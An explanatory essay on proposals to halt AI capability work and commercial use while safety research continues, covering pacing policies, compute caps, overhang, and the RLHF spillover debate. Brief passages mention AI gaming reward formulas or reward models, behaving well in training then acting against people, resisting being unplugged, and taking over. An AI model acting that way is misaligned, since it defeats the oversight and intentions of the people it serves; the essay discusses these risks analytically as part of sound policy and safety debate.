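# Arguments for limiting AI research to safety work and stopping capability work and commercial use

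## What would stop and what would continue

Under the safety-only proposal, researchers would stop making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable, and companies would stop selling it, until the safety problems are solved. Research on making AI safe would continue. Supporters argue that people should learn to control very capable AI before building it. By late 2026, large developers and legislators had begun to discuss rules that treat safety and capability research differently. Nearly all of these rules are much milder, but people often cite support for them as support for the full proposal.

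### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful one by training it on worked examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human or automated judges score highly, and setting it tasks, such as programming problems, whose results a computer can check. Both stages use compute, the processing work used for training, studying or running AI. Developers measure it in chip-hours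 or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

A finished model has two kinds of user. Customers pay to use it through a website, an app or their own software, which the industry calls external inference. The developer's staff also use it to write code, produce training data and run experiments, sometimes long before customers have access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their successors. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own count, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same. A ban on sales alone would not restrict this process, because developers could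 still use unsold models to speed up research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a made-up but plausible example of how a developer divides its compute. Research and training that raise capability take 64 percent. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and a little of that traffic feeds back into training. Safeguard classifiers, which are programs that monitor for misuse, take 4 percent. Research with little effect on capability, including safety research, takes another 4 percent, and 7 percent of the chips sit idle. At such a company, the safety-only proposal would stop most of this computing. Only the 4 percent for research with little effect on capability would clearly continue, since the classifiers would have no customer traffic to monitor. The freed chips could go to safety research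 if there were enough good experiments to run.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is work that enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. Training a more powerful successor to an existing model is a clear case. So is an experiment that finds a better training algorithm, even if nobody trains a bigger model that year, because developers can use the compute it saves to train the next model.

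Safety research is meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), interpretability (working out how a model gets from its input to its output), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), and safeguards against misuse. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the field and gives examples such as red-teaming, in which testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try, for instance, to get instructions for a dangerous chemical out of a model. Developers also build filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block such requests, and neither this nor red-teaming gives the model a new ability.

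Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify as safety or capability work. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, a second program learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the model toward answers that the second program scores highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the method among ways to reduce harm. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both goals, gives it as the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capability. Both descriptions are right, because a model that does what people ask is less likely to do something nobody wanted and is also a far better product. A capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect is called spillover. The guide also finds overlap in interpretability and evaluation, so there may be fewer clear cases than it first appears.

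People usually identify safety research by its aim and capability research by its result, and one project can meet both definitions, so anyone drafting a restriction has to choose which test decides. *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes by aim, addressing people who push the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". Larsen and Dean go by result, and count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, whatever else it achieves. Human-feedback training done for alignment would be allowed under the test of aim but not under the test of result. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward restriction, arguing that wrongly counting harmless work as capability work does less damage than the opposite mistake.

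### Which harms count as a matter of safety

People who agree on the test can still mean different things by "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions and defend the broadest, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the kind or size of harm. This includes work on racial bias, leaks of private data and misinformation, as well as terrorism and loss of control. Under the Catastrophic Conception, which they find in much of the field, safety research is wholly or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and manages hazards in built systems. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and most proposals for regulation.

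They give two main arguments for the broad view. First, they argue that the same methods work against small and large harms, and that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its pretraining text. A definition that puts the two in different fields hides this. Second, they argue that a field that ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent will prevent more of it than a field that rules some projects out in advance. They also worry that the narrow view lets developers talk about safety while resisting regulation. To the objection that catastrophe would get less attention, they answer that such work would keep its priority if it earned it, though they suspect it would not.

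Harding and Kirk-Giannini were writing about funding, conferences and who advises governments, not about a ban. Their case for a broad definition of safety research weakens when the definition decides what is exempt from a ban. An exemption has to exclude some research, and each kind of harm it covers is another reason to go on training models. For example, work to make a chatbot's answers more accurate reduces misinformation, so it counts as safety research under the broad definition. It also makes the chatbot better, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists factual accuracy among the topics that serve both capabilities and alignment.

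The narrow view also has a drawback because it would restrict work on present-day harms. A project to stop a model from leaking private data, for example, would be permitted only if someone could show that its lessons carry over to dangerous future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the researchers most likely to make that case are those who already hold the narrow view. This would matter less if companies withdrew their models from sale, because many present-day harms would shrink and the excluded researchers would have less to fix. If the products stayed on sale, the harms would continue, and a rule that stopped work on them would be hard to defend.

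Building AI to do good, for example to find new medicines, is not safety research under any of these definitions, because the harm it reduces does not come from AI. This work would stop under the safety-only proposal, at least where it needed a more capable model or a commercial service.

### Proposals from strongest to weakest

The proposals below are listed roughly from most to least restrictive. A pause means halting work to make frontier models more capable, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, with or without a halt.

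| Proposal | Research | Training | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | Safety research continues; capability research stops | No new frontier models | Sales stop |
| Pause with products kept | Capability research stops; safety research depends on the version | No new frontier models | Existing models stay on sale |
| Research compute cap | Capability research shrinks to a fixed share of compute; safety research can grow | Continues within that share | Sales continue and can grow |
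| Waiting period | Capability researchers may use only older models | Continues | Sales continue |
| Slower pace, method left open | Both kinds continue | Continues, with slower gains | Sales continue |

The ranking is rough because a pause can restrict safety research more than the safety-only proposal does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a version of a pause in which developers may use their chips only to serve customers and must switch off the rest. This rule is simple to enforce and makes frontier training impossible, but it also ends any safety experiment that needs the company's chips. The group treats this pause as a stopgap. It would like to set some compute aside for safety, but expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, since most research will probably be a mixture of both.

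A research compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Such a cap would therefore expand the commercial use that the safety-only proposal would stop. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very fast run of recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to put something more durable in place.

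A waiting period, or deployment lag, is a time after training when a new model may not be used for capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Customers could then have a model before the developer's researchers could use it to develop its successor, which reverses the usual order. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find a cap on AI R&D compute about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap slows progress immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later.

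Other proposals would restrict nothing until risk reaches a set level. In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors would judge whether a company stays below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and capability research could continue as long as it did. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, policy should push companies to move resources from the risky work to new applications or to safety.

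The least demanding proposal is to slow AI progress, without specifying how. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks can keep up, and adds that "progress will still seem fast". Amodei also argues that not building AI would deprive people of benefits such as cures for disease, which is a reason to reject the safety-only proposal outright. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) supports pacing but opposes a pause, which Leicht thinks would halt progress only for it to resume later from a worse position. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow AI down to give institutions time to adjust, without requiring any safety measures, or it could impose strict safety rules without limiting the pace of progress.

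A person can want AI development to slow down without supporting any part of the safety-only proposal. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They wanted the means to slow down, which is a much weaker request than asking their employers to stop.

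All these proposals have raised the same three questions: whether the restriction is justified, whether anyone can distinguish safety research from capability research, and whether developers and governments would accept it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hard part is whether restraint is desirable and feasible in practice, especially between countries. It presents regulation within one country as somewhat more promising, and notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to intervene. The last two questions are connected, because a company that stops capability research needs some assurance that its rivals have stopped too, and it cannot have that if nobody can tell their capability research from their safety research.

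## Up to 2022: the argument for finishing safety research first

The argument for putting safety research first began as advice about technology in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects, and considered what policy could do about them. He was skeptical of bans, because a technology with large commercial potential would probably get built even if it were banned, and no ban would be complete in a world of many independent countries. An incomplete ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

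Bostrom thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, and called this policy differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. This is much weaker than the safety-only proposal because it need not stop anything. In 2002 Bostrom even put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies to develop early. He argued that it could advise on policy and help defend against other inventions, and that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

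Nielsen (2024) remarks in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. He thinks it is hard in general to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. By 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, slowing the development of machine superintelligence had become a policy to debate. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, lists it as one.

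### Withholding safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the theory of alignment, applied similar thinking to its own results. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by executive director Nate Soares, announced that most of MIRI's research would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because the release would help safety in a specific way.

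Soares explained the worry with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. Publishing an insight about alignment is safe and useful if the insight resembles interval arithmetic, but may bring dangerous AI closer if it resembles probability theory. Soares thought that it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was, and that finding out could take years.

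MIRI also had a more practical reason. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. But MIRI expected more trouble with hiring, fundraising and getting useful criticism, and it expected to feel most of these drawbacks in full. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who found the step useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

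Under the policy, MIRI treated spillover as a reason for caution in its own safety research. The policy did not slow anyone else, and MIRI's evidence that it helped was the impressions of its own staff. MIRI did not want to give up on advanced AI either, and Soares wrote that never building it would be a tragedy comparable to extinction. In 2024 the institute shifted from technical research towards policy and outreach, as it explained in its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

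### Measuring both effects

Secrecy limits the damage after safety research has spilled over into capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked researchers to choose projects with less of this spillover, which they call a "capabilities externality". They pointed out that a researcher can often raise a model's safety score just by making the model smarter, and that more intelligence can help or harm safety.

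Raising a model's score on a safety measure is clearly an improvement if its general capability does not also rise. If capability does rise, it is unclear whether the model is safer overall, because someone could use the extra ability for harm. More accurate answers also mean a more capable model, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want truthful models to work on honesty or on calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

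They recommend measuring both effects and reporting them together. Their example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike anything in the training data. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A method that only raises accuracy therefore improves the safety score without making the model any safer than ordinary progress would have. Other methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy, and these are preferable.

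Hendrycks and Mazeika do not ask capability researchers to stop. They warn against setting safety against capabilities and want the two groups to collaborate. In response to the objection that safety researchers need more capable models to study, they say that there are already plenty of neglected problems, and that the rest of the field will supply stronger models in time. The second point depends on capability work continuing, which the safety-only proposal would not allow.

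### The argument and its critics

These works do not endorse the safety-only proposal, but between them they supply most of an argument for it:

1. Sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Methods for keeping such AI safe are not ready.
3. Capability is advancing faster than those methods.
4. The catastrophe could not be undone.
5. Therefore, capability work should wait until the methods are ready.

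MIRI argues that capability is likely to stay ahead of safety because developers can build very capable AI by trial and error, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Aiming such a system at a chosen task does require understanding. On this view, hiring as many safety researchers as capability researchers would not close the gap.

Irreversibility rules out the usual way of making technology safe, which is to let things fail and then fix them. Hendrycks and Mazeika express this with "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. For most machines, some number of nines is good enough. They think no number is enough when failure would be a permanent catastrophe, because each further nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten and, on a simple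 model, makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. This is a good reason to keep improving safety, but if no level of reliability is enough, safety methods will never be ready and there is no point at which the waiting should end.

Critics disagree with different steps:

- **Catastrophe.** Some people think the danger is imaginary or tiny. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has said that AI will be fine and that warnings of existential risk are irresponsible.
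- **Missing methods.** Others expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out for itself what is right, so that no special methods are needed. MIRI remembers this as a common reply in the late 1990s, and considers it confused.
- **Speed.** On the "AI as Normal Technology" view, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises, each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use. That would leave a lot of time for safety work. Programming is the obvious weak spot, since an AI system can get better at it in the lab, and may then speed up everything else.
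- **Irreversibility.** "We could just unplug it" is another reply on MIRI's list. It assumes that people would notice the problem in time and that the system could not stop them.

A last group of critics accepts all four premises but rejects the conclusion. The premises suggest that going ahead is dangerous, but they don't establish that waiting is safer. Some of these critics think rivals would continue the work, or that a halt would end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Others think capability work helps with safety. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, for example, argues that stronger models are better at alignment research.

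Waiting also does harm even if everyone cooperates, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a rough estimate of how much. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and the essay puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would abolish both, another year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now and how much to the survival of civilisation. According to the essay, a few years of delay would easily pass this test, but it is less certain that decades would. The case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls during the wait, so a very high risk that nobody is managing to reduce gives little reason to go on waiting.

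### Illustration: spillover against distance

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the safety-only proposal could work on its own terms. Safety needs *S* units of research. Dangerous capability is *C* units of progress away. Each unit of safety research spills over *r* units of capability. If only safety research continues, finishing it adds *r* × *S* units of capability, and the programme finishes first if

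*r* × *S* < *C*

With *S* at 100 and *r* at 0.3, the whole programme adds 30 units of capability. If *C* is 100, the researchers finish with 70 units to spare. If *C* is 20, they reach dangerous capability after about 67 units of safety research, with a third of the work undone, even though nobody has done any capability research.

The highest tolerable spillover is *C* divided by *S*. This is 1 in the early case and 0.2 in the late one, so spillover matters more as the danger gets closer. A programme that starts early can include projects that also make models better, but one that starts late has to favour work like the better kind of anomaly detection. This restriction may rule out some of the most needed safety research.

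Suppose that in ordinary development, two units of capability research accompany every unit of safety research. Capability then advances 230 units before the safety work is finished, and the researchers lose even when *C* is 100. The halt cuts this advance to 30 units, which is still too much when danger is 20 units away.

The model is heavily simplified. Nobody knows *S* or *C*, and a programme could pass the danger point without noticing. Units of research are not interchangeable, because some ideas depend on earlier ones and adding staff cannot speed them up. Spillover is also unlikely to be a steady 0.3. If MIRI is right, most insights add nothing and a rare one adds a lot, which is harder to plan for. Keeping results secret would reduce the spillover that reaches other developers. The model also assumes that the halt holds everywhere and that chips do not improve in the meantime. It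 treats the amount of safety research needed as fixed, but stronger AI systems might make that research easier. Some of it might even be impossible without them, in which case a complete halt could prevent the programme from ever finishing.

### Why so few people tried to slow AI down

Most people who feared AI did not oppose the companies building it, though the argument might have led one to expect that they would. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all begun with founders who talked about safety, and people worried about AI kept starting and investing in such companies.

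Alexander thought the case for turning against the AI companies was "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign to shame them would hurt those most capable of shame, and the lead would pass to companies that cared less. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to do so in 2044, and added China in 2048 as an even harder case. The dates were made up, and he conceded that a thirty-year delay might be different. He also valued the alliance with the companies, which paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Academic AI researchers, from whom the safety field hoped to recruit, might come to see the field the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

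He did consider regulation, including rules that would let only three large companies research advanced AI and would make them go slowly. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had suggested pausing as superintelligence came close so that the best minds could analyse the systems in minute detail. This is a version of finishing safety first in which capability work halts only near the end. It corresponds to the case in the illustration where *C* is 20 and spillover does the most harm. Hassabis could answer that research on nearly dangerous systems teaches more, so less of it is needed.

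In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) discussed Alexander's objections and added others she had heard. Critics of slowing down argued that delay would gain only a few years, that persuading enough people was hopeless, and that regulators did not understand the technology. They also argued that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks, that capability research was good training for safety research, and that careful people inside the companies could influence what the companies did.

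On the alliance, she points out that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and the typical researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, so asking them for caution is hardly a betrayal. She grants that companies might retaliate, but says that worrying about this is fear of punishment, not loyalty. On regulators, she answers that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it go well. That answer works for a general slowdown, but much less well for the safety-only proposal, because regulators would have to tell safety research from capability research. On delay, she thinks even two years could be worth a lot, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly.

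She answers the worry about losing a race with a series of small games. In an ordinary arms race, building costs each player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Building is then always the better choice. But suppose that building, by either player or both, also carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players own. The expected payoffs to one player become:

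| | Other player builds | Other player waits |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Wait | −10 | 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other, so if both wait, neither has a reason to start building. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. A player should always build if the chance is lower and never build if it is higher. The exact figures mean little because the payoffs are invented, but anyone who thinks the danger is small will still see an arms race. The games are therefore mainly useful for persuading people who already accept that AI could be catastrophic.

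Another of Grace's models applies to a single company that switches to safety research while its rival works only on capability. Grace assumes that unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and that the company's safety work is half as useful to the rival as to the company. With the other values Grace chose, the company does best to put all its effort into safety and lose the race, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. Other plausible values give different answers, and Grace claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious. The result also depends on the rival using the research, which MIRI's policy of secrecy would have made harder.

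In her essay, Grace uses "slowing down" to mean anything from less funding for AI to halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only such a halt comes close to the safety-only proposal. She tentatively favours doing something to slow AI, and says her main point is that people should think about it.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace rejects the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology, arguing that people do it all the time. She lists cases where concern about safety or ethics drastically slowed research or use, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, geoengineering, recreational drugs, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year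 worldwide. Many countries have avoided human genetic modification without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Alexander, despite his doubts, also cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that effectively stopped an industry.

Grace adds that commercial pressure is often weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

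The list is good evidence that the development of a technology isn't inevitable. It is weaker evidence that the safety-only proposal would work, because people mostly slowed these technologies without first completing a programme of safety research, and some of the restraint was probably a mistake. The vaccine ban, for example, may have caused many deaths. AI also has far more funding than cloning did.

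The closest precedent is research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 they agreed to a moratorium because some experiments might create dangerous organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines and prohibited certain experiments. Biologists have since relaxed some of the rules. The field worked out its precautions and resumed after only about a year, but these were mostly ways of containing organisms that biologists already knew how to handle, whereas AI researchers would have to invent new methods.

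### Would a halt store up a sudden jump?

Even a successful halt might end badly, because chips would keep improving while capability research stopped. When the halt ended, developers could train much larger models than before, and several years' progress might arrive at once. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. Such a jump would be worse than steady progress because safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of capability, and they may need that time most when models are close to being dangerous. Grace mentioned several arguments of this kind in 2022 and said they could go either way.

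A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman examined the objection in *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, the research group that also published Grace's essay. He identifies two conditions for a jump after a limit on training compute: the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way round it, and progress must then be able to catch up with where it would have been. He argues that full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, and because progress brings in the revenue, investment and staff that support further progress. He does not know how much of the gap developers could close.

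In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, looking for steady growth, then a pause imposed from outside, then a rapid return to the old trend. He found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Two years of very fast gains followed, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend. Optical cables fit this pattern much better, but their pause came from technical difficulties, not a ban. A LessWrong discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* added the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case.

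Heninger suggests that temporary bans seldom end completely. The coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban expires, and looser rules often replace it, as happened with recombinant DNA. Investors and students also lose interest in a banned field. If bans are almost never lifted all at once, the graphs in his search contain few tests of what happens when one is. Although they are fairly good evidence that an AI halt would not end overnight, they are poor evidence that a sudden end would be harmless.

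A reader objected that AI may be different because its bottleneck could be compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses. In Heninger's essay, the partial answer is that AI companies buy so many of the world's specialised chips that a halt would slow chip improvement too. The land speed record fits this, since jet engines kept improving during the pause because there was demand for them in aircraft. The size of the jump therefore depends on which proposal governments adopt. If companies stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, they will keep buying chips and the overhang will grow. Stopping commercial use as well would remove most of the demand for chips, so on this point the full safety-only proposal is safer than the milder pause.

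Ideas, like chips, can accumulate during a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, with fewer people working on it and experiments harder to run, though automated research could speed it up again. Permitted safety research would also add to the unused ideas. In the illustration, the finished programme leaves 30 units of capability that developers could use at once. This matters little if the safety methods are ready by then. The bad case is a halt that collapses halfway, leaving better chips, some unused ideas and unfinished safety work.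 Stein-Perlman suggests raising the limit gradually, or requiring each large training run to pass safety tests, so that the restrictions don't all end on the same day.

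## 2017 to 2024: safety research that also made AI more capable

The illustration above used an invented rate of spillover. People arguing about the real rate usually start with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers helped develop and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This suits games, which come with a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write down the right reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. If engineers reward the robot using a simple formula for cleanliness, it will often find a way to score well without doing what they wanted.

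The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem to the concern that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also pointed out that a solution would let people use reinforcement learning for many more tasks. The work therefore aimed to improve both safety and capability from the start.

In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each clip a total reward *R*. The researchers adjust this program until its predictions match the person's choices, using the formula

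P(person prefers clip 1) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If the first clip's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the person prefers it is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn a high predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. The person has to keep judging clips during training, because the system may otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

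People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. Most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games required between half an hour and five hours of their time. People taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula, in about an hour. On some tasks, the system did better with human feedback than with the real score.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A language model trained only to predict text has a similar problem, because predicting the next words of a web page is different from following a user's instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this in GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples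 and then applied the 2017 method, using the rankings to fit the reward model. They called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

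InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no better on two tests of social bias. It followed most harmful instructions, and when asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size.

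In one sense this was clearly a capability gain, because a model less than a hundredth the size is far cheaper to run. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model also took little compute, 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

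However, InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Human feedback made the model much more useful without improving the skills those tests measure. People who worry mainly about what a model could do in expert hands will see little spillover here, but there is a lot for those who worry about the money that useful products bring into AI.

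Ouyang and colleagues call a loss of performance caused by alignment an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training. They wanted a low tax for safety reasons, since developers may not adopt a method that makes their products worse. But a safety method that developers adopt because it improves their products will also help them sell those products and pay for the next model.

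OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT by the same methods as InstructGPT, with slightly different data. The company said that human feedback had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers, and it made the chatbot free to try. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch, according to a UBS estimate quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

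### Christiano's defence and the critics' answer

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 work, led some of the follow-up research at OpenAI and left the company in 2021. In January 2023, as ChatGPT's audience was growing, he explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) why he still thought the work had been worth doing.

He never expected human feedback to solve alignment by itself. People struggle to judge the consequences of an advanced system's actions, and a system might behave well in training and act against them later. But he thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from scarce human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on such expensive judgments was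 impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked.

In response to the charge that he had sped up dangerous AI, Christiano said that human feedback was not yet very important commercially and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also said that other people would have developed the method once it became profitable. He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution was probably a small share of total progress. He also thought that holding back useful methods would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest.

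In a later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten.

A critic in the comments thought this was far too low. The critic argued that human feedback was roughly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

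Part of the disagreement was about what "investment" meant. The critic was counting total spending of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano readily accepted an increase of that size. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of this money would go directly into building general AI, and partly because a race might have effects that are hard to estimate.

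These figures are all estimates, and they cover different things. Christiano's few days are for his own work, while the estimates in weeks are for the whole ChatGPT release, only part of which depended on human feedback. If the critic's figure of sixteen weeks is right, one successful product can cancel nearly a third of the year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a fairly ambitious policy, a strict cap on research compute.

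Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concluded that the method had mattered a great deal. Other commenters thought Microsoft had done the alternative training poorly. Because the account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was a guess, the episode did little to settle how much the method mattered.

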